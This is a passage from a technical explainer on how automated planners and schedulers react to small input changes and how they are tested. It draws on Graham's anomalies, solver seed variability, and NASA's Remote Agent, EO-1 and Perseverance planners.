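The cause is the same each time. Task 9 is the longest task and the last on the list. In the original problem, it starts early only because its four competitors must wait for task 4. Each change frees some of those competitors sooner, so they take the processors and task 9 runs alone at the end. Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides, attributes this to the priority rule, which takes little computation but does not account for what the scheduler could gain by breaking strict priority. Here, the scheduler would gain a lot by reserving one processor for task 9.

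An exact optimiser would avoid this problem because the old start times remain valid under all three changes, so the best possible makespan can't rise. The list scheduler would also do better by reusing its old start times than by computing new ones. The old times give a makespan of 11 with the shortened tasks and still give 12 in the other two cases.

The order of the list matters just as much. Swapping only tasks 3 and 4 gives a makespan of 16. Task 4 then starts immediately, and the tasks competing with task 9 again start before it.

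### How bad can it get?

Graham proved a limit on the damage. Let *M* be the makespan with *n* processors. Then change the problem by reordering the list, shortening tasks, removing ordering constraints and using *n*′ processors, in any combination. The new makespan *M*′ satisfies

*M*′ / *M* ≤ 1 + (*n* − 1)/*n*′.

In the example, the bound is 1 + 2/3 with three processors, so no such change could push the makespan past 20. With a fourth processor, the bound is 1 + 2/4, which limits the makespan to 18. As long as no processors are removed, the new makespan stays below twice the old one.

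The proof counts processor time in the new schedule. Graham works backwards from the last task to finish, building a chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Whenever a processor is idle, another is running a task from this chain, because otherwise the idle processor could have started the chain's next task. The old schedule also had to run these tasks in sequence, and they were at least as long then, so the chain takes at most *M*. While it runs, at most *n*′ − 1 processors are idle, so the total idle time is at most (*n*′ − 1)*M*. The total work is at most *nM*, because the old schedule completed at least as much work on *n* processors in time *M*. Work and idle time together fill *n*′ processors for time *M*′, so *n*′*M*′ ≤ *nM* + (*n*′ − 1)*M*. Dividing both sides by *n*′*M* gives the bound.

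Since some list always produces the best possible schedule, the theorem also implies that a greedy schedule on *n* processors is at most 2 − 1/*n* times as long as the optimum, whatever the list. Graham constructed examples that reach this bound or come arbitrarily close to it by changing only one thing, so no smaller bound holds in general. He thought little was known about how typical such cases are, though he mentioned early computer simulations in which differences of around 10% were quite common.

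A better priority rule is to always start the ready task at the head of the longest remaining chain. This rule would start task 9 as soon as task 1 finished, and it gives the best possible makespan in all four versions of the example. In general, though, its worst case is not much better than 2 − 1/*n* times the optimum, contrary to what Graham had hoped to prove. If the tasks have no ordering constraints, the rule amounts to starting the longest task first, and its schedules are at most 4/3 − 1/(3*n*) times the optimum, which is about 22% too long with three processors.

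These guarantees hold for a simple model. *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints* (Garey and Graham, 1975) extends that model to tasks that draw on limited resources, but a spacecraft scheduler also has time windows and may drop an activity that doesn't fit. An increase in makespan from 12 to 13 minutes is normally a small loss, but if the relay pass ends at minute 12, the scheduler may have to drop an activity.

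The anomaly also means that a greedy scheduler can meet a deadline in a test where every activity takes its longest expected duration, yet miss it when activities take less time. In Graham's example, the scheduler meets a 12-minute deadline with the longer durations but misses it with the shorter ones.

### Reordering the model file

All of Graham's changes except the reordered list alter the problem itself. Some changes alter only how the problem is written down. The order of the actions in a domain model, or of an action's preconditions, has no meaning, but a file has to list them in some order, and a planner reads them in that order.

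Howe and Dahlman (2011; first published in 2002) tested whether the order in which a task's description is written affects whether planners solve it, in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*. They took 410 tasks from the 2000 planning competition and made ten versions of each by randomly reordering the actions and the preconditions within them. They then ran 13 planners, several of which were versions of the same program, and counted the tasks for which each planner solved all the versions, none, or only some. A planner that ignored the order would solve either all the versions of a task or none of them.

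Every planner had mixed results on at least 14 tasks, solving them under some orderings and failing under others. The share of tasks with mixed results was 3–4% for the two steadiest planners and about 40% for the most sensitive ones. The shares are higher without the tasks that a planner never solved. One planner solved 111 tasks in every version and another 167 in only some versions, so it failed on at least one version of 60% of the tasks it could solve at all. Some of the planners make random choices, which may account for part of this variation. The planners are also very old.

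Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, repeated the exercise with newer planners and controlled more carefully for randomness. They re-ran a speed-focused track of the 2014 planning competition with 12 planners and 260 tasks from 13 domains. For each domain model, they generated 50 random orderings of the predicates, the actions, and the preconditions and effects of each action. Even the small blocks-world model has about 1.7 × 10¹² possible orderings. They gave each planner five minutes per task, ran every experiment three times and took the median.

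A planner called Probe solved 104 tasks with the most favourable ordering of each domain model and 67 with the least favourable. In a domain about building roads and moving cars, it solved between 4 and 15 of the 20 tasks depending on the ordering, and another planner, Jasper, solved between none and five. Probe ranked eighth by median score, but could have come second or eleventh with orderings picked to help or hurt it. These are the extremes of 50 orderings, so an engineer who writes a model in some ordinary order should expect smaller differences. Still, a competition or test campaign uses only one ordering, and that ordering is arbitrary.

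Vallati and colleagues attribute most of the effect to tie-breaking. A search often holds many states with the same best score, and many programs take the one that comes first or last in memory. The order in the file determines which one that is, so reordering the file can lead to a different search. The order of preconditions has a smaller effect on speed, because a planner that first checks the precondition least likely to hold can reject an action sooner.

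Some planners were barely affected. Cedalion solved 144 or 145 tasks whatever the ordering, which Vallati and colleagues suggest is because it builds on Fast Downward, a planning system that sorts the actions alphabetically before it starts. Sorting takes little computation and removes one source of sensitivity, but it presumably creates another, because renaming an action can change its position.

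In this study, a good ordering tended to be good for a whole domain. The best one solved every task that any of the other orderings solved. Engineers can therefore tune the order to make a planner faster, and Vallati and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 25 times. But a harmless-looking edit, such as moving an action to the top of the file, may also slow the planner on every task in the domain. The order of the facts in the initial state and of the goals raises the same issue, and software often generates these afresh for each task. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (2023), a review, describes separate work on ordering them by Vallati and Serina in 2018.

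### Random seeds

Sensitivity in running time is easiest to see in solvers that always return an optimal answer if they finish. Engineers often write scheduling problems as mixed-integer programs, in which the solver minimises a linear function under linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. A variable might be 1 if activity A comes before activity B and 0 otherwise. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the much easier problem that remains, called the relaxation. If such a variable comes out as 0.5, the solver splits the problem into a case where it is 0 and a case where it is 1, and treats each case the same way. It discards a case once the relaxation shows that no solution in it can beat the best found so far. The order of the splits doesn't affect the optimal value, but it can have an enormous effect on the running time.

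Lodi and Tramontani's *Performance Variability in MIP* (2013) traces the issue to an example Emilie Danna reported in 2008, using a sports-scheduling problem called *10teams*. The same solver with the same settings took 0.41 seconds on one type of computer and 41.39 seconds on another. On the first, it solved the problem without splitting it into cases, while on the second it explored 1,426 cases.

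Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) reported the largest recent measurement in *When Solvers Get Moody*. They ran the SCIP solver 100 times on each of 1,009 problems from a standard library, with a limit of four hours per run. Between runs they changed only the random seed, the number from which a program derives its arbitrary choices, and with it the order of the variables and constraints. Most of the problems were fairly stable. A minority were not, and size did not reliably predict which ones, since some small and usually quick problems varied a great deal.

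On one of them, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 of the 100 were still going after four hours. A single test of that problem would miss these long runs 89% of the time, and ten tests with different seeds would all miss them about 31% of the time. This is the heavy-tailed pattern again, within a single task. The library listed another problem as unsolved, but two of the 100 runs solved it, one in about two minutes and the other in nearly three hours.

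The total number of problems a solver solves can stay nearly constant even when its results on individual problems change. *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026) reports runs of Gurobi, a commercial solver, with five different seeds. Each run solved between 385 and 390 problems, but only 376 were solved under every seed, while 400 were solved under at least one, so success on 24 problems depended on the seed. The total matters to someone comparing two methods, but an operator who needs today's schedule cares about a single problem, which might be one of those 24.

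Ties are again a large part of the explanation. The relaxation often has many equally good solutions. Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026) point out in a second study, *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering*, that these solutions all give the same bound on the cost but can leave different variables with fractional values, so the solver splits the problem differently. They deliberately generated several of these solutions and ran the solver from the five most promising in parallel until one run finished. On 130 problems with up to 50 seeds each, the number of runs that finished rose from 3,792 to 3,894, and on the problems that the ordinary solver handled reliably, the median variability fell by 9%. These gains are modest given that the method used six processors and the ordinary solver used one.

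Fixing the seed makes runs repeatable, which helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it doesn't make the solver less sensitive. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) notes that even a deterministic solver can behave differently when someone permutes the rows and columns of the same problem. A deployed scheduler gets a new problem every day, and any difference in the data can change how the solver breaks ties as much as a new seed would, so varying the seed is a simple way to estimate how fragile a result is. On its support pages, Gurobi recommends solving the same model with many different seeds to find out whether its performance is highly variable.

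### Measuring the distance between two plans

To study sensitivity in structure, engineers need a number for how different two plans are. In 2006, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, in *Plan stability*, proposed one for cases where a plan stops fitting during execution and something has to replace it. Their distance between an old plan *A* and a new plan *B* is

|*A* \ *B*| + |*B* \ *A*|,

the number of actions that the new plan drops plus the number that it adds. Suppose the rover was going to drive from base to rock 1, photograph it, drive on to rock 2 and photograph that. The new plan visits rock 2 first. Both plans contain the two photographs, but neither of the old drives appears in the new plan, which has two drives of its own, so the distance is 4.

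Fox and colleagues call a replacement stable if this distance is small. They found that adapting the old plan gave more stable plans than planning again from scratch, and could also be quicker. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible distance. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022) presents what it describes as the first approach that does, by translating the repair into an ordinary planning task. The planner must then find an optimal plan for that task, which can be hard in the worst case.

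Counting actions misses some differences that matter. Two plans with the same actions in a different order have a distance of zero. So do any two schedules for the same activities, because a scheduler changes only their times. Schedules can instead be compared by adding up how far each start time has moved. In Graham's example, adding the fourth processor moves six of the nine tasks by a total of 20 minutes, while dropping the two constraints moves five tasks by a total of 13. Yet dropping the constraints lengthens the makespan more, to 16 minutes rather than 15, so quality has to be measured separately from distance. Other researchers have compared the states that two plans pass through, or given extra weight to actions that involve bookings and promises to others.

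Any measured distance also needs a baseline. If a planner returns plans 10 actions apart when only the random seed changes, a distance of 10 after a change in the weather is no evidence that the weather affected the plan.

### When should the plan change?

A large change in the plan can be the right response to a small change in the input. A planner that returned the same plan for every input would have no sensitivity, but it would be useless. If the drive takes 61 minutes and the picture can't reach the orbiter in time, a good planner should send the rover to another rock, even if that plan is very different from yesterday's.

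Trying the old plan on the new input shows whether the change of plan was justified. If the old plan is now invalid, or much worse than the new one, it was. If the old plan is still valid and nearly as good, the change brings little benefit and may waste earlier work. Operators may have approved the old plan line by line, other teams may have booked an antenna around it, and engineers may have simulated it. Switching between two equally good plans does no harm if nobody has seen or relied on the old one. Reordering the file or changing the seed never justifies a worse plan or a missed deadline, because the task is the same.

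The same comparison protects against Graham's anomalies. When a task gets shorter, the scheduler can check that its old start times are still valid and replace them only if the new schedule is better. The shorter task then can't make the result worse.

Engineers can also make a planner switch plans less often by having it minimise the cost of the plan plus a penalty for its distance from the current one. In the two-route example, a penalty of one minute for each action dropped or added means that changing route adds two minutes. With the sand at 62 minutes and the detour at 61, the planner stays on the sand, since the detour counts as 63. It switches only when the sand takes more than 63 minutes. Once on the detour, it returns to the sand only if the sand drops below 59. The penalty stops the planner from switching back and forth whenever an estimate changes by a minute or two.

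But it only moves the abrupt change, and it makes the planner harder to test. Between 59 and 63 minutes, the route now depends on the rover's previous plan, so the same map can produce two different plans. A test has to specify the previous plan as well as the current input.

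## What can tests on representative inputs show?

A planner has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so testers sort them into equivalence classes, groups that the program should handle in the same way, and try one or two inputs from each. If a payroll program applies one tax rate to every salary from 20,000 to 40,000 euros, a correct result at 30,000 is good evidence that the result at 31,000 is also correct. Testers also try salaries at the edges of the class, because a programmer may have written "less than" where the rule was "at most".

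The method assumes that inputs in one class behave alike. Payroll testers can find the thresholds in tax law, but a planner's thresholds depend on how all the activities and resources interact, and nobody writes them down. A tester might put all the rover's drives of 30 to 90 minutes in one class, even though a 60-minute drive gets the picture to the orbiter in time and a 61-minute drive doesn't.

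Because of Graham's anomalies, a scheduler that passes the hardest-looking test may still fail easier ones. Some planners also succeed with one ordering of a model file and fail with another, though any sensible tester would put both orderings in the same class of inputs.

### The 3/n bound

Testers can do without classes if they draw their inputs at random from the conditions that the planner will meet in use. Suppose the planner fails on a fraction *p* of those inputs. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. To find the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%, set

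(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If all *n* tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*, because a planner with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in twenty.

With 289 tests the bound is about 1%. A planner that makes one plan a day could therefore fail nearly four times a year. Showing that a planner fails at most once in a million plans takes three million tests without a failure.

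The bound holds however complicated the planner is, however many inputs are possible and however sensitive the planner is to them, because it doesn't rely on nearby inputs giving similar results. But its conditions are hard to meet. The tests must follow the same distribution as real use, and before a launch nobody knows how often a camera will jam. The test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct, must catch every failure. The program must also stay the same. If one of the *n* tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, must start counting again.

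The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over all inputs, which can hide failures on the most important ones. Suppose one plan in a thousand follows a serious fault on the spacecraft, and the planner fails on all of these. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, well under the bound for 289 tests. There is also about a 75% chance that 289 random tests would include no such emergency.

### Choosing tests for the Remote Agent

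In 1999 the Remote Agent became the first AI system to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Its executive put the spacecraft in a safe idle state and requested a plan that would start between one and four hours later, so the planner had that long to find one. The planner combined the state of the spacecraft with goals from a stored mission profile, tried one choice after another, and backtracked when choices conflicted. During the search it got further goals from the navigation software and the duration of each turn from the attitude-control software. If a fault interrupted the plan, the executive returned the spacecraft to an idle state and requested a new plan from that state, which might now include a stuck camera switch. Nobody on Earth could review a plan before the executive carried it out.

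Smith and colleagues described this planner's input with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the health of the camera, the length of each turn and the planner's random seed. Several parameters had infinitely many values, so the team tested only a few values of each, such as ten start times and six turn durations. These still allowed about 30 billion combinations. Operational rules excluded some of them (the 12-hour mission profile, for example, never included thrusting with the ion engine), but far too many remained to test them all.

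They chose cases in two ways. The all-values method starts from a baseline input that is known to give a valid plan and changes one parameter at a time until every tested value has appeared. If parameter *i* has *vᵢ* values, this takes 1 + Σ(*vᵢ* − 1) cases, or 54 for the 20 parameters. Because of the operational rules, the team had to build three separate sets, with 119 cases in total. When one of these cases failed, the tester knew which change had caused the failure. This was especially useful when the planner returned nothing, leaving no faulty plan to examine.

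The all-pairs method chooses cases so that every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of each other parameter. Suppose a rover test has three parameters with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Camera | Ground | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warm | rock | full |
| 2 | warm | sand | low |
| 3 | cold | rock | low |
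| 4 | cold | sand | full |

Any two columns of the table contain all four possible pairs. The saving grows quickly with more parameters, because one test of a 20-parameter system covers 190 pairs. The Remote Agent's tested values form about 2,500 pairs, and 126 cases covered those the rules allowed. Since the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, a few hundred can cover a system with 80 parameters or more. But all four tests in the table would miss a fault that appears only when the camera is cold, the ground is sand and the battery is low.

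Another 22 cases tested the planner's interfaces with other software. The three groups add up to 267 cases, although Smith and colleagues give the total as 289. The difference is 22, so they may have counted the interface cases twice.

### Two oracles and six weeks of work

Two oracles checked the results. One checked only whether the planner had returned a plan within the time limit, and the other checked whether the plan was correct. Feather and Smith describe the second in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*. Their program loaded each plan into a database and translated the planner's more than 200 constraints into database queries. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes. When engineers changed the domain model, the program translated the constraints again.

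Checking plans against the domain model shows only that the plans are consistent with that model. The team therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in formal logic, and spacecraft experts reviewed an English version of each. The testers could also use the database to check some of the modelling. The planner's constraint language was so limited that engineers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several constraints. The query language could often express the rule whole, so the testers could check whether plans that satisfied the constraints also satisfied the rule.

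Even with this much automation, one round of testing took nearly six work-weeks. Running the cases and the oracles took only about half a day. Three weeks went into updating the test cases and tools, because almost every release of the software changed the format of some input. Another week and a half went into reviewing the oracles' output. If an oracle reported that 50 cases had no plan, a person had to work out whether 50 bugs or one had caused the failures. At this pace, one person would need about 1,200 years to run the three million tests that the one-in-a-million target requires.

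### What the Remote Agent tests found

Smith and colleagues counted the bugs by the method that found them:

| Kind of bug | Found by all-values | Added by all-pairs | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| **Total** | **104** | **25** | **64** |

Changing one parameter at a time found more than half of the 193 bugs. Testing all pairs added only 25, which suggests that most of these bugs appeared under many different combinations of values. Smith and colleagues expected triples to add even fewer. Pairs mattered more for bugs that kept the planner from finding a plan in time, adding 12 of the 32 that the two methods found, compared with 5 of the 42 bugs that produced incorrect plans. A planner often runs out of time because several constraints interact, and changing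 one value may not be enough to make them conflict.

The two methods together found 88% of the known bugs in the first two rows and half of those in the other two. These percentages cover only bugs that somebody found, so they give no estimate of how many remained. Only one late-plan bug turned up by other means, which could mean that few were left or that nobody else was looking for them.

One bug that both methods missed depended on three times: how long the ion engine took to start, how long the spacecraft took to turn from its thrusting position to the first asteroid, and how soon the next opportunity for navigation pictures began. The team found it by luck while putting the system together. Whether testing all triples would have caught it depends on which values the testers tried. Suppose a planner mishandles any gap of less than five minutes between the end of the turn and the start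 of the picture window. The testers try engine starts of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, turns of 5, 15 and 25 minutes, and windows that begin after 60, 120 and 240 minutes. The smallest gap in any of the 27 combinations is 60 − 30 − 25 = 5 minutes, so every test passes. A window that began after 58 minutes would have exposed the fault. Smith and colleagues note that their testers chose values by intuition, but could have used an equation relating the three times to decide which values to test.

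They also concentrated on variations of the two mission profiles they expected to use. Shortly before the experiment, they had to cut the main profile from six days to two, delete five goals and move others, for operational reasons outside their control. Their account of the effect is inconsistent. They first write that the new profiles exposed no new bugs, which was fortunate because there would have been little time to fix them. Two pages later they write that the shorter schedule had no slack between activities, which increased backtracking and caused new failures to find a plan in time. They may not have counted a search that was merely too slow as a bug, but they don't say so.

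The planner showed no faults in flight, although a deadlock in the executive interrupted the experiment. An experiment of a few days involves too few plans to estimate a failure rate well, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

The 3/*n* bound on the failure rate would not have applied to these tests, because the testers selected the cases by hand and by formula, not at random from the conditions of the flight. Many cases failed, the engineers changed the program, and the testers then ran much the same cases again. Passing a case after the program has been repaired to pass it is weak evidence about other inputs. The deliberately awkward inputs probably found more bugs than 289 random ones would have, but their results can't be converted into a failure rate.

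### Twenty-five start times

Once the final goals were fixed, Smith and colleagues used a different method to test plan start times. They examined the slack in the baseline plans, meaning how far each activity could move before it ran into something else, and worked out by hand which start times would change the plan's structure. They found 25 such boundary times and ran 88 cases at, near and between them. The tests exposed two new bugs, and the results implied that the planner would fail to find a plan at only 0.5% of possible start times, or about 14 minutes in total if the start times are spread over the two-day mission.

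Random testing could easily have missed this. With 289 random start times, the chance that none falls in the bad 0.5% is about 23%, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 600 tests. Boundary testing needed far fewer tests because the testers set the boundaries between their classes where the plan changes. They also learned which start times to avoid.

But the 0.5% is only as reliable as the list of boundaries. If the testers overlooked one, there could be more failures between two start times that both worked. They could analyse the boundaries by hand only because nearly everything except the start time was fixed. When three parameters vary, the boundary is a surface rather than a point in time, such as all combinations of engine start, turn and window that leave exactly five minutes.

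### Six simulated years of EO-1

The Earth-observing satellite EO-1 posed a harder problem, since its planner had to run for months and react to events detected on board. A program called CASPER planned observations and transmissions to Earth, and could add new ones when the software detected a volcanic eruption or a river flood. An executive called SCL turned the plans into spacecraft commands. Cichy, Chien and colleagues calculated in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (2004) that trying just one normal and one faulty value for each parameter would require 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, tests. Each test took a few hours on average, and at two hours each, running them one after another would take nearly 16 million years.

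The testers decided early on to focus on safety, because they could tolerate a missed picture but not damage to the spacecraft. Each test covered seven simulated days. The first group of tests followed a baseline scenario that engineers understood well. The second varied the parameters at random around their normal values, using bell curves that kept 95% of the values within the acceptable range. For example, pictures normally lasted 8 seconds but could last 6 or 10. Other versions of these tests deliberately favoured unacceptable values. In the third group, the simulator also changed the spacecraft's state during a test, sometimes in ways unrelated to the planner's commands.

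This method is closer to random testing than the Remote Agent's was. But the bell curves reflected what the engineers considered acceptable, which may differ from how often each condition occurs in orbit.

In six months the team simulated more than six years of operations, nearly all on ordinary computers that ran faster than real time. These computers couldn't reproduce the flight processor's timing, and the test equipment that did reproduce it could run only in real time. Before a version of the software could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for one simulated year on the ordinary computers, one month on boards that ran the flight operating system, and one week on copies of the flight hardware.

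A version of the 3/*n* bound applies to continuous operation. If a system runs for time *T* without failing, its failure rate is at most 3/*T* with 95% confidence. Even if the simulated conditions had matched those in orbit exactly, one year without a failure would therefore have shown only that the rate was at most three failures a year. The most realistic tests gave the weakest statistical evidence because they were the slowest. The week on flight hardware would have shown only that the rate was at most three failures a week.

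The choice of oracle also affected which errors the tests could find. On the ordinary computers, the simulator checked activities against CASPER's own domain model, so it could not expose an error in that model. The team therefore wrote a safety monitor without using either CASPER's or SCL's model. It read the actual commands and checked only for violations of the safety and operating rules.

### What the EO-1 tests missed

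EO-1 began making observations under the software's control in January 2004. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) reports that errors in the models of the spacecraft were the most common cause of anomalies in flight. Many of these errors had escaped testing because the mission had no highly realistic test equipment, and the simulators the team wrote as a substitute were based on wrong assumptions about the spacecraft.

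In July 2004, for example, the software failed to start a transmission. SCL's model required the radio's current and voltage to be at the right levels before the radio was switched on, but on the real spacecraft those readings were valid only once it was on. The test equipment had no radio, so the simulator always reported the levels of a radio that was already on. Every test therefore satisfied the condition, and running more tests on the same simulator would not have exposed the error. Operators started the transmission by hand, and the engineers deleted the condition.

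Another anomaly occurred in January 2005, when operators made an unscheduled contact with the satellite and switched on the radio themselves. CASPER's model allowed the radio to be switched on only when it was off, so a plan to switch it on again counted as a conflict. CASPER resolved the conflict by deleting the next scheduled contact. The operators switched the radio off when they had finished, but CASPER did not restore the contact because its start was too close, so a brief change in one input removed an activity planned for hours later.

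In the four anomalies that Tran and colleagues describe in detail, the software lost opportunities or repeated a command, but didn't issue a dangerous one, which gives some support to the decision to concentrate on safety. Model errors are prominent in systems other than EO-1 too. The workshop organisers Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that in their experience most errors were in domain models, because the search program changes little from one application to the next.

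### Measuring how much of a model the tests use

A coverage metric measures how much of a system's possible behaviour a set of tests exercises. For ordinary software, testers often count the lines of code that their tests run. This count is not very informative for a planner, because a search program may run nearly all its code on a single task while using only a small part of its domain model.

Feather and Smith's checker already reported which of the planner's constraints each plan had exercised. For example, a plan without thrusting automatically satisfies the rule that an idle period must follow every period of thrusting, so it doesn't test that rule. Smith and colleagues proposed extending these reports into a metric for whole test suites, which should exercise every constraint in each of the ways it can apply. They also proposed that suites cover conflicts between goals. If goals A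 and B both use power, testers would overload the supply once with several As, once with several Bs, and once with a mixture.

Simple coverage is not enough for the rover, because one test can achieve it without showing that each condition matters. The plan *drive*, *warm-up*, *take-image*, *send-data* uses all four actions and satisfies every precondition in the model. Testing standards for aviation software use a stricter criterion. For each condition in a decision, tests must show that changing that condition alone changes the outcome. For the rover, a tester can set up two tasks that start at the rock, one with the camera warm and the other with it cold. If the goal is to store an image, the first plan needs only *take-image*, while the second must warm the camera first. This difference shows that the condition *camera-warm* has its intended effect.

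Coverage can show which parts of a model the tests have neglected, but not which parts the engineer left out. Neither measure would lead a tester to the missing entry described earlier, where the engineer forgot that driving cools the camera. The test that reveals it starts at the base with a warm camera. With the correct model, the planner must warm the camera again after the drive, and with the faulty one it doesn't. But nothing in the faulty model connects driving with the camera's temperature, so a metric computed from that model gives the tester no reason to try a drive that starts with a warm camera.

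Smith and colleagues calculated that covering the Remote Agent's full range of goals, with up to three of each type, would need 140 parameters. All-pairs testing would take only 175 cases with three values per parameter, or 337 with five. But many of the combinations would be impossible to satisfy, and the tester often couldn't tell those from failures of the planner. Smith and colleagues add that high coverage is useful only if it correlates with finding more defects, which nobody had measured for planners.

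### Comparing one plan with another

An oracle can check fairly easily whether a plan is valid, but checking that it is optimal is in general as hard as finding an optimal plan. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* makes the same point about learned policies. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by running the planner on two tasks whose correct answers have a known relation, called a metamorphic relation. If the planner's answers violate this relation, the tester can conclude that at least one is wrong without knowing either correct answer.

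Several such relations hold for any optimal planner. Adding a goal can't lower the cost of the best plan, since a plan that reaches all the goals also reaches the original ones. Removing an action from the domain model can't lower the cost either, and reordering the model file must leave it unchanged. If an action of cost *c* leads from the original state to state *u*, the best plan from the original state costs at most *c* plus the cost of the best plan from *u*.

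The last relation would catch the suboptimal plan in the earlier example of weighted A\*. There the search returned a plan of cost 12 and passed over state *u*, which it could reach at a cost of 2. If the tester starts the planner from *u* and it returns a plan of cost 8, joining the path to *u* with this plan gives a plan of cost 10, which proves that the first plan wasn't optimal. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a learned planner for a simulated household robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when it was given a stop to make on the way.

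Weighted A\* doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, so this violation isn't a bug, but metamorphic relations can still test its guarantee that a plan costs at most *w* times the optimum. Suppose *w* = 1.5, and the planner returns a plan of cost 100 for one version of a file and a valid plan of cost 60 for a reordered version. The optimum is then at most 60, so the first plan should have cost at most 90. Either the program contains an error or its estimates of the remaining cost are sometimes too high. A greedy scheduler that works as designed can still violate the natural relation that shortening tasks should not lengthen the schedule, as Graham's anomalies show, so a test of that relation measures sensitivity to inputs rather than correctness.

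Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. A planner whose plans all cost exactly 20% too much would satisfy the relations about extra goals and reordered files on every task. Testers can find out how weak their relations are by planting faults in the program, a technique called mutation testing. They might reverse a comparison, or make the search discard a state it should keep, and then count how many of the damaged versions their tests catch. Researchers have tried this on a constraint solver, the type of program that many schedulers use. They compared fast and slow implementations of the same constraint, which was very effective at exposing random changes to the code. *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) combines mutation testing with metamorphic relations to test whether planners return optimal plans.

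Planted faults are more like bugs in the search program than errors in the domain model. Fox, Goldberg and their co-organisers considered model errors more common. A planner that finds optimal plans for a wrong model satisfies all these relations.

### Searching for the inputs that fail

Testers can also generate inputs with a fuzzer, a program that makes many small random changes to an input, runs the system on each changed input, and keeps those that cause new behaviour as starting points for further changes. Fuzzing suits a planner that is highly sensitive to its inputs, because the fuzzer can move step by step towards a region where the plan changes abruptly.

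*Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi Agent Path Finding Algorithms* describes a fuzzer for programs that plan routes for several robots on one map. The fuzzer changes the map and the robots' positions together, because a new wall may matter only if two robots need the same corridor. A quick feasibility check removes invalid scenarios, so a program that finds no routes in a remaining scenario must have missed a solution. This helps with the problem Smith and colleagues faced with arbitrary goals. The fuzzer uses metamorphic relations to judge the quality of the routes.

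PlanFuzz is a fuzzer that looks for overly cautious decisions in driving software, whereas most such fuzzers look for collisions and broken traffic rules. It places harmless objects, such as boxes or parked bicycles, where they leave the car's path clear, then searches for an arrangement that makes the car stop permanently or abandon a manoeuvre. The search favours arrangements that bring the planner closer to changing its decision. PlanFuzz has found such faults in open-source driving software. A person has to write its oracle, the rule that objects outside the car's path should not make it stop, so PlanFuzz can't detect a wrong decision that no rule covers.

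A fuzzer's results don't bound the failure rate on real inputs, because the inputs it tries are not a random sample of them. It may find no failures because it missed the inputs that cause them, and if it finds a hundred, all of them could come from conditions that almost never occur.

Testers can get a failure rate by combining the two approaches. Suppose a fuzzer, or an engineer who knows the domain, has found that the rover's plans change abruptly for drives of 58 to 62 minutes, and the operators expect such drives on 2% of days. The testers draw 500 random inputs from inside this range and 500 from outside it. Ten of the tests inside the range fail, and none of the others do. Failures inside the range then contribute about 2% × 2% = 0.04% to the overall rate. If the testers had drawn all 1,000 inputs at random from ordinary use, only about 20 would have come from the range, and they would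 have had a 67% chance of seeing no failures.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary drives. Five hundred passed tests put an upper bound of 0.6% on their failure rate, which is 15 times the 0.04% contributed by the range where the testers found all the failures. The 0.04% depends on a forecast of how often drives in that range happen. If the terrain is rougher than expected and they happen on 10% of days, their contribution is five times as large, or 0.2%, even though the planner and its test results are the same.

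## How was the planner on the Perseverance rover designed and tested?

For more than two and a half years after landing, the Perseverance rover worked to a fixed timetable. Operators on Earth set the time of every activity, nap and period of heating in advance, as they had for earlier Mars rovers. An activity that overran could make the rover cancel the next one, so operators estimated durations generously. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that they aimed for fewer than one such cancellation in a hundred plans. The generous estimates left the rover idle when activities finished early. On the older Curiosity rover, Parjan and Gaines report, activities ran 28% shorter than planned on average. At that rate, five hours of planned activities leave about 84 minutes unused. Waiting also drains the battery, because the rover uses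 more power when awake than its generator produces.

Operators send instructions for one or more sols (Martian days, about 40 minutes longer than Earth days) and can't correct the timetable during the day. *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) estimates that a third to a half of the time, the rover's data arrive too late for the team to plan the next sol. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began work in 2016 on a planner that could adjust the timetable on board, and the planner took control on 5 October 2023.

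### Placing activities on a small computer

The planner runs on a 133 MHz processor that it shares with about 90 software tasks, some of them critical to the rover's safety. It consists of a scheduler and an executive. Operators send a file of up to 100 activities, each with a priority, an expected duration, when it may run and the resources it needs.

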